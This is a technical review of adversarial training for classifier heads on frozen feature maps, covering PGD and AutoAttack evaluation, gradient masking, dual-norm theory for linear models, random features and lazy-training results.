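# Adversarial training of a classifier on frozen features: when it works and what it assumes

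## Frozen features, attacks and how robustness is measured

An image classifier built from a neural network consists of two functions applied in turn. The feature map φ turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a list of numbers. The head, usually a single matrix W, turns those numbers into one score per class. The whole model is f(x) = Wφ(x), and it predicts the class with the highest score. Ordinary training adjusts both parts together, but practitioners often train only the head. They take an already trained feature map, freeze it, meaning that its parameters no longer change, and fit a new W for the task at hand. This takes far less computation than training the whole network.

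Someone who knows a neural network of either kind can often make it misclassify an image by changing the image too slightly for a human to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The best-established remedy is adversarial training, which means training the model on such images. It normally adjusts every parameter, but with a frozen feature map it can adjust only the head. Whether that is enough depends heavily on the features. Published results range from near-total failure to robustness scores above those of ordinary adversarial training, though the tests behind the high scores need the most careful scrutiny.

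### Attacks and adversarial training

If a model correctly assigns an input x to class y, an adversarial example at perturbation size ε is an input x′ within distance ε of x that the model assigns to a different class. The inputs within distance ε of x form the ε-ball around x. Most of the experiments on images measure distance in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale.

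The standard way to find an adversarial example is to search the ball for the point where the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) is highest. Adversarial training puts that search inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

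For each training example, the attack (the inner maximum) finds the permitted perturbation δ that maximizes the loss. Training (the outer minimum) chooses parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses small. If the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no permitted perturbation can make the model misclassify it. But this guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network in a reasonable time.

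Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. The attack starts at x or at a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Each step moves every pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π then pulls the result back into the ball. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) trains with ten steps of size 2/255 at ε = 8/255, enough to cross the whole ball. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from x.

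Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found many distinct maxima with very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

### What freezing changes

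With φ frozen, the objective becomes

min over W of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(Wφ(x + δ), y) ]

Freezing φ shrinks only the outer problem. The attacker still edits pixels and computes the gradient through both parts of the model, because φ(x) varies with x even when φ's parameters are constant.

As the attacker moves x around its ball, φ(x) sweeps out a region of feature space that depends on φ and ε but not on W. If the regions of two images from different classes overlap, the attacker can give both images the same features, and every head, however it is trained, will then get at least one of them wrong.

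Below the ceiling, robustness still depends on the head. Suppose the head is a vector w that chooses between two classes by the sign of the score w·φ(x). A perturbation δ changes the score by w·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)), which is at most ‖w‖ times the distance that the features move. The change can be far smaller than this bound if w puts little weight on the directions in which the attacker can move the features furthest. Adversarial head training optimizes for such a w, while clean head training, which uses only unmodified examples, does not do so directly.

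Freezing also makes the outer problem easier. For any fixed perturbation, the usual cross-entropy loss is convex in W, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the search for W has no poor local minima. The inner problem is as hard as before unless φ is linear, in which case the best attack has a closed form.

Freezing the weights alone may not freeze the features. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale activations using running averages of the data. If those averages keep updating while the head trains, φ changes. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) therefore also fix these averages in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*.

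Their study also fills in all four combinations of clean and adversarial training for the two parts of the model:

| | Clean head training | Adversarial head training |
|---|---|---|
| **Features trained cleanly** | Any robustness arises without adversarial examples | Adversarial examples can shape only the head |
| **Features trained adversarially** | Any gain over the cell above comes from the features | Both parts have met adversarial examples |

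An experimenter obtains adversarially trained features by training a complete network on perturbed images, then fits a new classifier head on the frozen features. Each row of the table uses the same features, so comparing results within a row shows what the head contributes, while comparing results within a column shows what the features contribute. The table does not include random, untrained features, which are the subject of much of the theory.

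### Penultimate features and tangent features

People usually freeze the penultimate features, which are the activations that feed a network's last layer. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, note that most work on robust features uses "features" in this sense. Fitting a linear head to these features in a pretrained network is called linear probing.

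Tangent features, a second kind of feature, are the derivatives of a network's output at an input x with respect to every parameter, φ(x) = ∇θ f(x; θ). They measure how much the output at x would respond to a small change in each parameter.

For example, the network f(x) = a·max(0, bx) has two parameters, a and b. With a = 2, b = 3 and x = 1, the hidden unit's activation is max(0, 3) = 3 and the output is 6. The derivative of the output with respect to a is the activation, 3. Because the unit is active, the derivative with respect to b is a·x = 2. The tangent features at x = 1 are therefore (3, 2).

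These numbers predict what small parameter changes do. Raise both a and b by 0.1, and the tangent features give a new output of 6 + 3(0.1) + 2(0.1) = 6.5. The true value is 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. Raise both by 1 and the prediction is 11 against a true value of 12, so the approximation gets worse as the parameters move away from their starting point. In general,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇θ f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

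and the right-hand side is a linear model. Its features are frozen at θ₀, and its trainable weights are the displacements θ − θ₀. Centered training drops the first term, the original network's own output.

The first tangent feature in the example, 3, is also the network's only penultimate feature. In any network with a linear last layer, the penultimate features are among the tangent features, because the derivative of the output w·h(x) with respect to w is h(x). A head on the tangent features that puts weight only on the last layer's coordinates is an ordinary linear head. *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning* (Mu, Liang and Li, 2020) builds a classifier on tangent features, with one term for the penultimate features and another for the gradients of the upper layers.

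The lowest adversarial training loss that a tangent head can reach is therefore never higher than the lowest that a linear probe on the same network can reach. This guarantee does not extend to the robustness of a cleanly trained head, which may come to rely on extra coordinates that an attacker can easily move. The 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) that Loo and colleagues use has 512 penultimate features and millions of tangent features. Software can compute the weighted sum of the tangent features directly, without writing them all out, and Loo and colleagues report that training this way takes about twice as much compute as ordinary clean training.

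The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their tangent features. In the example, x = 1 has features (3, 2) and x = 2 has features (6, 4), so the kernel is 13 between x = 1 and itself and 26 between x = 1 and x = 2. At x = −1 the hidden unit is inactive, so both features are zero, and so is the kernel with any other input. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) shows that when a small gradient step corrects the output at one input, the output at another shifts in proportion to the kernel between them. A step that corrects the toy network at x = 1 therefore moves its output twice as far at x = 2 and not at all at x = −1.

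Training normally changes the kernel because it changes the parameters. After the step from (2, 3) to (2.1, 3.1), the tangent features at x = 1 are (3.1, 2.1). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that in the limit of infinite width, under a suitable scaling, the kernel stays constant during training. Golikov and colleagues give the intuition with a single hidden layer of n units whose summed output is divided by √n. Each weight then receives updates of order 1/√n, which are too small to matter individually, but the n units together still change the output as much as needed.

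Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this regime "lazy training" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. The tangent features barely change during training, so the network behaves like its linear approximation. They showed that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant, because tiny parameter changes are then enough to fit the data. Width is therefore not the essential cause. In their experiments, convolutional image networks did worse when trained this way, and they doubted that laziness explains the success of deep learning.

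Networks of practical size do seem to settle into something like a fixed tangent kernel, but only after an early phase in which the kernel changes quickly. The kernel at random initialization can therefore differ greatly from the one learned some epochs later, and an experimenter can freeze either. Most theorems about fixed tangent features concern the initial kernel, which limits what we can conclude from them about trained networks.

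### How far to trust a robustness score

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Mądry and colleagues popularised the measure as accuracy under PGD with a fixed step size. Any such figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack tries only a limited number of points in the ball of allowed perturbations around each image. An image that the attack fails to break counts as robust even if an adversarial example exists, so a weak attack produces a high score.

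The score also means little without ε. Huang and colleagues' best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has an accuracy of 91.74% at ε = 2/255 and 72.03% at ε = 8/255. They trained all its parameters adversarially, using 50 million synthetic images, and its figures are a fair baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by freezing the feature map.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing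 any prediction. For a linear head, replacing W with 100W leaves every decision boundary where it was but can still make the attack fail.

Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. On 49 published models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% under the other version. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10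 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible one.

Such failures are called gradient masking. The model has adversarial examples, but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. They broke six completely and the other in part. The warning signs they list include a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attack without gradients beating one that has them, and a success rate that doesn't rise with ε or doesn't reach 100% when the attacker may change the image without limit.

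Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these checks do not cover every case and so cannot serve as a conclusive test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the testing literature, cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can also mask gradients at some settings of batch size and learning rate.

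Gradient attacks can miss weaknesses in a classifier that uses tangent features. Adding a bias c to the toy network gives f(x) = a·max(0, bx + c). The derivative with respect to c is 2 when the hidden unit is active and 0 when it is not, so this feature is a step function of x. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a gradient attack gets no information about a jump that could change the prediction. Networks built from these units have many such steps among their tangent features. Loo and colleagues did not settle whether the steps matter in practice. They tested with PGD, which they acknowledge was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against linearized ones.

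Attacks on models that use randomness when they classify need a further correction. If a model adds fresh noise to each input, the gradient from one draw may point in a quite different direction from the gradient of the model's average output. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average output instead. Because the gradient of an expected output equals the expected gradient, the attacker computes gradients for many random draws at the same point and steps along their mean. Croce and Hein average 20 draws per step when they run PGD on randomized models. Under their evaluation, one defence that combined randomness with adversarial training fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

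RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, excludes defences that depend on randomness at test time, partly because evaluating them carefully takes much more computation. An experimenter who controls the noise can avoid this extra computation by fixing the noise in advance, as Huang and colleagues do when they test a linear probe on the features of an image-generating diffusion model. The feature map is then deterministic, so its gradients no longer vary between draws of the noise.

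## Linear models and random features, where the theory is exact

When the feature map is linear, the strongest attack has a simple formula. This formula gives a model's true robust accuracy without running PGD or AutoAttack, and it shows exactly what adversarial training does to the head. It doesn't hold for nonlinear features, but theorists have derived something close to it by letting the number of random features go to infinity or by letting the attacker perturb the features directly.

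### The worst-case margin of a linear classifier

Let φ(x) = x, so that the features are the input coordinates themselves, and let a head w predict a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of wᵀx. The margin y·wᵀx is positive when the prediction is correct, and a perturbation δ changes it by y·wᵀδ. Under an ℓ∞ attack every coordinate can move by ε independently. The attacker therefore sets δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ| for each coordinate and by ε‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 attack, which limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best perturbation points straight against y·w and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. One formula covers both cases:

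min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·wᵀ(x + δ) = y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖*

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm, the largest value that wᵀδ can take when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

An attack can therefore change the prediction exactly when ε‖w‖* ≥ |wᵀx|. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) starts from this condition. The distance from x to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm, |wᵀx|/‖w‖*.

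The formula extends to a head u on any frozen linear feature map φ(x) = Ax. The score is uᵀAx, so the weight vector on the input is Aᵀu. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove that a prediction is safe from an ℓ∞ attack if its margin exceeds ε‖Aᵀu‖₁, and from an ℓ2 attack if it exceeds ε‖Aᵀu‖₂. With several classes, the same test applies to the difference between the predicted class's weight vector and each other class's. The norm of u alone does not determine robustness, because replacing A with 10A and u with u/10 shrinks the head tenfold without changing how robust the classifier is.

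Steunou and colleagues use this result to argue for sparse features, each of which depends on only a few pixels. They compared ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which projects images onto the directions in which they vary most, with a sparse version. Accuracy fell more slowly under attack on the sparse features when the classifier was a small nonlinear network, both for handwritten digits and for telling airplanes from frogs. Their theory supports the advantage of sparse features better for ℓ∞ attacks than for ℓ2 attacks. Their PCA projection never lengthens a perturbation, and a sparse projection with unit-length rows cannot improve on that, so sparsity does not tighten their ℓ2 bound.

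### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

The dual norm changes which features are worth using. Suppose, for example, that an input has one strong feature that averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and 100 weak features that average 0.1 each. The attacker can move every feature by ε = 0.2.

A head with weight 1 on the strong feature has an average margin of 1.0, which the attack reduces by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, to 0.8. A head with weight 0.1 on each of the 100 weak features has the same average margin, 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0. But its weights sum to 10, so the attack reduces the margin by 0.2 × 10 = 2, to −1.0.

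Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to every feature. The two heads then have the same accuracy on clean data, and nothing in that data favours one over the other. The most accurate clean head uses everything, weighting each feature by its mean:

| Head | Mean margin, clean | Mean margin, attacked | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1.0 | 0.8 | 84% | 79% |
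| Weak features only | 1.0 | −1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| All features, weighted by their means | 2.0 | −0.2 | 92% | 44% |

Clean head training therefore favors a head whose accuracy an attacker can push below chance. Adversarial head training avoids this by dropping the weak features, which lowers clean accuracy by eight points. A feature with mean μᵢ contributes at most |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε) to the average attacked margin, so any weight on a feature whose mean is below ε in absolute value lowers that average.

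Adversarial head training cannot help if the feature map supplies only the weak features. The average margin under attack is the sum of 0.1wᵢ − 0.2|wᵢ| over the features, which is at most −0.1‖w‖₁, so no nonzero head has a positive average margin. A nonlinear head would not help either. The attacker can move every weak feature 0.1 against the label, half of what the budget allows, which gives both classes the same distribution and prevents any classifier from beating chance.

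These results depend on the attack norm. Under an ℓ2 attack with the same ε = 0.2, the head on the weak features has ‖w‖₂ = √(100 × 0.01) = 1, the same as the head on the strong feature, and both keep a margin of 0.8. The ℓ∞ attacker gains by making many small changes at once, and an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of those changes.

### Adversarial training as a norm penalty

Most classification losses fall as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss is simply the loss at the worst-case margin, ℓ(y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖*). Adversarial training of a linear head therefore needs no attack at all. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), the worst-case loss on one example is

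max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖*)

As long as every example has a positive loss, the average adversarial loss is the ordinary hinge loss plus ε‖w‖*, so adversarial training is exactly clean training with a norm penalty. This equivalence ends once any example's worst-case margin exceeds 1, because that example then adds neither loss nor penalty. An ordinary penalty such as weight decay, by contrast, keeps shrinking the weights however well the head fits the data.

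The attack's norm determines the type of penalty. An ℓ∞ attack produces an ℓ1 penalty, which the lasso uses to set many weights to exactly zero. This is how adversarial training drops the weak features in the example. Training against an ℓ2 attack shrinks the weight vector as a whole, as ridge regression does.

In regression with squared loss, the attacker pushes the prediction further from the target on whichever side it already lies. If r is the error on the clean input, the worst-case loss is

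(|r| + ε‖w‖*)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

The last term is a ridge penalty when the attack is ℓ2. The middle term strengthens this penalty when errors are large, so the penalty's strength changes during training. In *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) shows that for stochastic gradient descent on high-dimensional Gaussian data, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression, and the ratio of the size of the weights to the size of the remaining error determines its penalty. Because of this adaptation, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights, whereas one does for ordinary least squares without noise.

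### Nonlinear features: an easy outer problem and a hard inner one

Part of this simplicity survives for every frozen feature map. Write the worst-case loss on one example as

F(W) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(Wφ(x + δ), y)

and suppose that ℓ is convex in the scores, as cross-entropy and squared loss are. Take two heads W₁ and W₂ and a mixture of them, W = tW₁ + (1 − t)W₂ with t between 0 and 1. For any fixed δ, the scores of W are the same mixture of the scores of W₁ and W₂, so convexity gives

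ℓ(Wφ(x + δ), y) ≤ t·ℓ(W₁φ(x + δ), y) + (1 − t)·ℓ(W₂φ(x + δ), y) ≤ t·F(W₁) + (1 − t)·F(W₂)

The right-hand side does not depend on δ, so the inequality also holds for the δ that maximizes the left-hand side. Hence F(W) ≤ t·F(W₁) + (1 − t)·F(W₂), so F is convex. The average of such functions over the training set is also convex. The proof requires only that φ stay fixed, so it covers both random features and the features of a large pretrained network.

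But F contains an exact maximum, and an attack such as PGD supplies only a lower bound on it. The proof shows how much this matters. Suppose the attack finds a perturbation whose loss is within η of the true maximum, and let g be the gradient of that loss with respect to W. Then for every other head W′,

F(W′) ≥ F(W) + g·(W′ − W) − η

With suitable step sizes, gradient descent on the head therefore gets within about η of the lowest possible worst-case training loss, where η is how far the attack falls short of the worst case. Only η is uncertain, and it can be large when φ is nonlinear.

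Suppose a classifier has one input coordinate x and two frozen features, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with head weights 1 and 2. At x = 0.1 the score is 0.1, and an attacker who wants to raise it may move x by up to 1. The slope at 0.1 is positive, so a gradient attack moves right and stops at x = 1.1, where the score is 1.1. The true maximum is 1.8, at x = −0.9. A random restart would find it in this example, but no practical number of restarts covers every case for an image with thousands of coordinates and a network with thousands of kinks like the one at x = 0.

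Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, face the same difficulty in a two-layer network with a frozen first layer. Their guarantees assume that the min-max problem has been solved, and they leave open how to solve it.

### Random features in the high-dimensional limit

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found a nonlinear setting in which the inner problem is again solvable. Each input x has d independent standard normal entries, and the target is y = βᵀx plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. The frozen feature map has N hidden units of the form max(0, w·x) − 1/√(2π), where each w is a random unit vector. The head θ is trained adversarially on n examples with squared loss, against ℓ2 perturbations of length at most ε. The analysis is for the limit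 where N, n and d grow in fixed proportions.

A perturbation of fixed length, spread over many nearly orthogonal random directions, barely moves most of the hidden units, so very few switch on or off. The network is then almost linear within the attacker's reach, and the largest error that the attacker can cause is

|y − f(x)| + ε·‖sum of θₗwₗ over the active units‖₂

plus a remainder that vanishes as d grows. The vector inside the norm is the gradient of the model's output at x, which takes the place of w in the dual-norm formula. Hassani and Javanmard then show that this norm is almost the same for nearly all training inputs, so adversarial head training again amounts to a norm penalty, now with a weighted norm of θ.

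They prove that replacing each random feature with a linear function of the input plus independent Gaussian noise does not change the limit. A theorem about Gaussian min-max problems then reduces the calculation to an optimization over five numbers, which gives the trained model's exact limiting adversarial risk, meaning its expected worst-case squared error on a new input. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched this risk closely.

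With almost no attack, their curves have the shape familiar from other work on large models: the risk peaks when the number of features N equals the number of training examples n, then falls, and is lowest with infinitely many features. Under stronger attacks, with three training examples per input dimension and no label noise, the shape depends on ε. For ε up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at some finite N above n and rises when more features are added. For ε of 1 and above, the risk climbs from the start, peaks at some N above n, and then declines, but it never returns to 1 + τ², the risk of a model that outputs zero for every input. The adversarially trained head is therefore worse than that model at any number of features. Extra features can still do harm when there is more data. In one setting with ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, the risk rises with N/n over the whole plotted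 range.

Even with random features, the head has a better option at large ε than these poor results. Setting θ to zero is always possible, and a strong enough extra penalty would bring the risk down to 1 + τ². Adversarial training does not find this solution because it minimizes the worst-case error on the training examples, which a head with many features can fit closely without doing well on new ones. The attack is also severe, since moving x by ε = 1 along β changes βᵀx by one full standard deviation. The definition of risk holds the target y fixed during this move, so the model is penalized for following a change in the true signal.

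Vilucchio and colleagues remove such cases by counting only consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged. They study classification in a linear model with hidden variables. Earlier results show that training a classifier in this model is equivalent to training one on random features in the same high-dimensional limit. When they tune both the ridge penalty and the size of the training attack, they find no general rule that more features hurt. Over the range they plot, extra features leave the ordinary robust error roughly constant or slightly higher, but reduce the error under consistent attacks. The error under consistent attacks is flat or rises slightly, however, if they count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. With extremely many features, the overall error under consistent attacks rises instead, and the error on initially correct inputs falls.

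An overparameterized head has one advantage in this model. The attacker perturbs the d hidden variables, so when there are more than d observed features, the head can put weight on directions that those variables do not affect. This weight does not increase the norm that the attacker exploits. Vilucchio and colleagues note that their model describes random features and lazy training but not networks that learn their features.

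### When cleanly learned features are enough

Random features are chosen without regard to the task. If clean training has instead found the right features, freezing them can leave the lowest achievable adversarial risk unchanged. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove this for targets that depend on a high-dimensional input only through a few directions, whose span is the relevant subspace. Under ℓ2 attacks and squared loss, a model that uses only this subspace can achieve the lowest possible adversarial risk, provided that the target and the relevant coordinates are statistically independent of the remaining coordinates.

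The proof replaces any model f with its average over the irrelevant coordinates. The averaged model ignores those coordinates, so attacks on them have no effect. Against an attack on the relevant coordinates, averaging cannot raise the expected squared error, because f's dependence on the irrelevant coordinates only added noise to its predictions. An ℓ2 attacker who can perturb every coordinate also does no better against the averaged model than one limited to the relevant coordinates, since removing the irrelevant part of a perturbation never makes it longer.

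One can therefore train the first layer of a two-layer network on clean data, freeze it, and train only the head adversarially. Once the first layer is accurate enough, the number of further examples needed does not grow with the input dimension. Not every frozen feature needs to be robust, because adversarial training of the head selects the robust ones, if there are any, much as it selected the strong feature in the example above.

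Both conditions are necessary, as two linear examples show. Suppose the target is uᵀx and the inputs have covariance Σ. The most robust linear model under an ℓ2 attack has weights (Σ + cI)⁻¹Σu for some positive c that depends on ε. If Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, u is proportional to (1, 1) and c = 1, the weights are proportional to (0.8, 0.5). The robust model gives more weight to the coordinate with more variance, but a feature map that kept only uᵀx would discard the information needed to do this.

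When the coordinates are independent, the ℓ∞ attack is small, and no entry of u is close to zero, the best weights are u − cε·sign(u) for some positive constant c. Every weight shrinks by the same amount, so the small ones shrink proportionally more. A head on the single feature uᵀx generally cannot produce these weights, because it can only rescale all the entries of u by the same factor. The theorem does not apply to most image experiments, because they use ℓ∞ attacks and pixels are far from independent.

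Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues compared this two-stage method with adversarial training of all layers from a random start, in simulations with 100 input dimensions, 100 hidden units and ℓ2 attacks of size 1. Training the first layer on clean data beforehand gave clearly lower error under attack. On handwritten digits with ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3, ten epochs of clean training followed by ten of adversarial training reached 87.2% robust accuracy, against 82% for eleven epochs of adversarial training alone. The second stage of the digit experiment retrained every parameter, so the result supports clean training as a starting point but does not test frozen features.

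### Perturbing the features instead of the input

Another way around the hard inner problem is to change the attack. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, add the perturbation to φ(x) and not to x. They work with kernel methods, which fit a linear function f(x) = w·φ(x) on a fixed feature map that may have infinitely many dimensions. The algorithm needs only the kernel, the inner product φ(x)·φ(x′). If the attacker may add any vector of length at most δ to φ(x), the problem is linear again and the worst-case squared error is

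(|y − f(x)| + δ‖w‖)²

Minimizing the average of this expression requires no search for adversarial examples. Ribeiro and colleagues do it by repeatedly solving an ordinary kernel ridge regression. After each round they update the weight on each example and set the penalty strength to δ² + δ × (average absolute error)/‖w‖, so the penalty is stronger when the data are noisier. They also prove that δ can be set without knowing the noise level. On clean benchmark data, a default δ proportional to 1/√n performed at least as well as ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty.

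The guarantee against real attacks is one-sided. If no permitted change to the input moves φ(x) by more than δ, then the worst case in feature space is at least as bad as the worst case in input space, and a model that withstands the first withstands the second. Using the method as a defence therefore requires knowing how far an input attack can move the features. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the squared distance between the features of x and x′ is 2 − 2·exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²). A feature radius δ thus covers every input change of Euclidean length up to

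√( ln(2/(2 − δ²)) / γ )

With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. The paper's table has δ where this calculation gives δ², so the table overstates the protected radius when δ is below 1. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε on d coordinates can have Euclidean length ε√d, so protecting against it in high dimensions requires a much larger δ.

A larger δ also allows more attacks that no input could produce. Under the Gaussian kernel, every feature vector has length 1, and the distance between any two is less than √2. At δ = 0.71, the feature-space balls around any two inputs overlap, so a feature-space attacker can make any two inputs indistinguishable. With γ = 1, that radius covers real input changes of length up to about 0.54, and inputs that are far apart remain easy to separate under those changes. Protecting the model against impossible perturbations as well as possible ones lowers its accuracy.

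The results on Abalone, a standard dataset for predicting the age of shellfish, show both the protection and its downside. The scores are R², the share of the target's variation that a model explains. A negative score means the model does worse than always predicting the mean.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
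| Feature perturbations, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input perturbations, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbations, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Models trained on feature perturbations resisted real input attacks much better than models trained on input perturbations, which barely improved on ridge regression. This is surprising because solving the input problem exactly at the test radius would give the lowest possible worst-case error on the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that their feature-perturbation version is easier to optimize. The difficulty with the input version would have to come from weak attacks during training or too few training steps, because the outer problem is convex for a fixed kernel and so has no poor local minima. The training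 radius may also have contributed, but it is unclear which value was used, since it is 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table's labels.

The same closed form works for a linear head on any frozen network, where it amounts to penalizing the norm of the head. But a deep network has no equivalent of the Gaussian kernel's distance formula. Finding the largest distance an attacker can move φ(x) requires maximizing a nonlinear function of the input, which is in general as hard as the inner problem that the method avoids.

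## Neural networks whose features stay at their random start

The tangent features of a randomly initialized network are nonlinear in the input, so the strongest attack on a head that uses them has no simple formula. But proving that the head is vulnerable takes only one successful attack, and near a random start a single gradient step is often enough. Some theorems use this to show that lazily trained networks are easy to fool. Others show that adversarial training in the lazy regime can push the worst-case training loss close to zero. The two groups reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how large the head may become and what the network outputs before training.

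### One gradient step is enough

When an input x has length 1, a linear score w·x with d independent standard normal weights is typically about 1 in size, while w has length close to √d. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, so it is typically about 1/√d. For a 28 × 28 image, d = 784 and the distance is about 1/28, or 4% of the image's length.

Random networks with hidden units of the form max(0, w·x) share this weakness because they are almost linear over such short distances. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that a multi-step gradient attack succeeds against random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues showed in 2021 that one gradient step is enough for wide two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues extended this to deeper ones.

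Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, carried the result over to trained networks. They study

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aₛ·max(0, wₛ·x)

with m hidden units. The output weights aₛ are random signs that never change. The vectors wₛ start with standard normal entries, and training may move each of them by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant. Since each wₛ has a starting length of about √d, this is a tiny relative change in a wide network. The trained network is then close to its own starting output plus a linear head on the initial tangent features.

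For any input of length 1 chosen before the random weights are drawn, with high probability a gradient step of length on the order of 1/√d changes the predicted class for every network in this regime. The theorem requires a width between about d^2.4 and an upper limit that grows like exp(d^0.24). Therefore, for any distribution of unit-length inputs, every such network has a robust error of at least 90% at a perturbation size of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. This includes networks trained adversarially and networks with near-perfect clean accuracy.

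The proof compares the size of the output with the size of its gradient with respect to the input. The output starts at order 1. Training changes each of the m activations by at most C₀/√m, and the network divides their sum by √m, so the output moves by at most C₀ and remains of order 1. The gradient starts with a length of order √d. Training changes it directly by a constant amount. Training also changes the gradient by switching some hidden units on or off, but at most about √m of them switch, too few to cancel the initial gradient. The gradient also stays nearly constant over a distance of 1/√d, so a step of that order changes the output by a constant amount, enough to reverse its sign.

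The weakness thus comes from the random function that the network computes before training. This function has a slope of order √d, and training cannot remove or outweigh it because the weights can move only a limited amount.

Wang and colleagues tested this on handwritten zeros and ones, shrinking the images to vary d from 25 to 784. All their cleanly trained networks had a test error below 1%, and the smallest gradient step that changed a prediction shrank roughly as 1/√d. They then trained networks of width 1,000 adversarially, projecting the weights back into the permitted region after each update. Accuracy under PGD attack fell sharply to zero once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d. For full-size images that is 0.18, or 18% of the image's norm, so the constant multiplying 1/√d matters at this scale.

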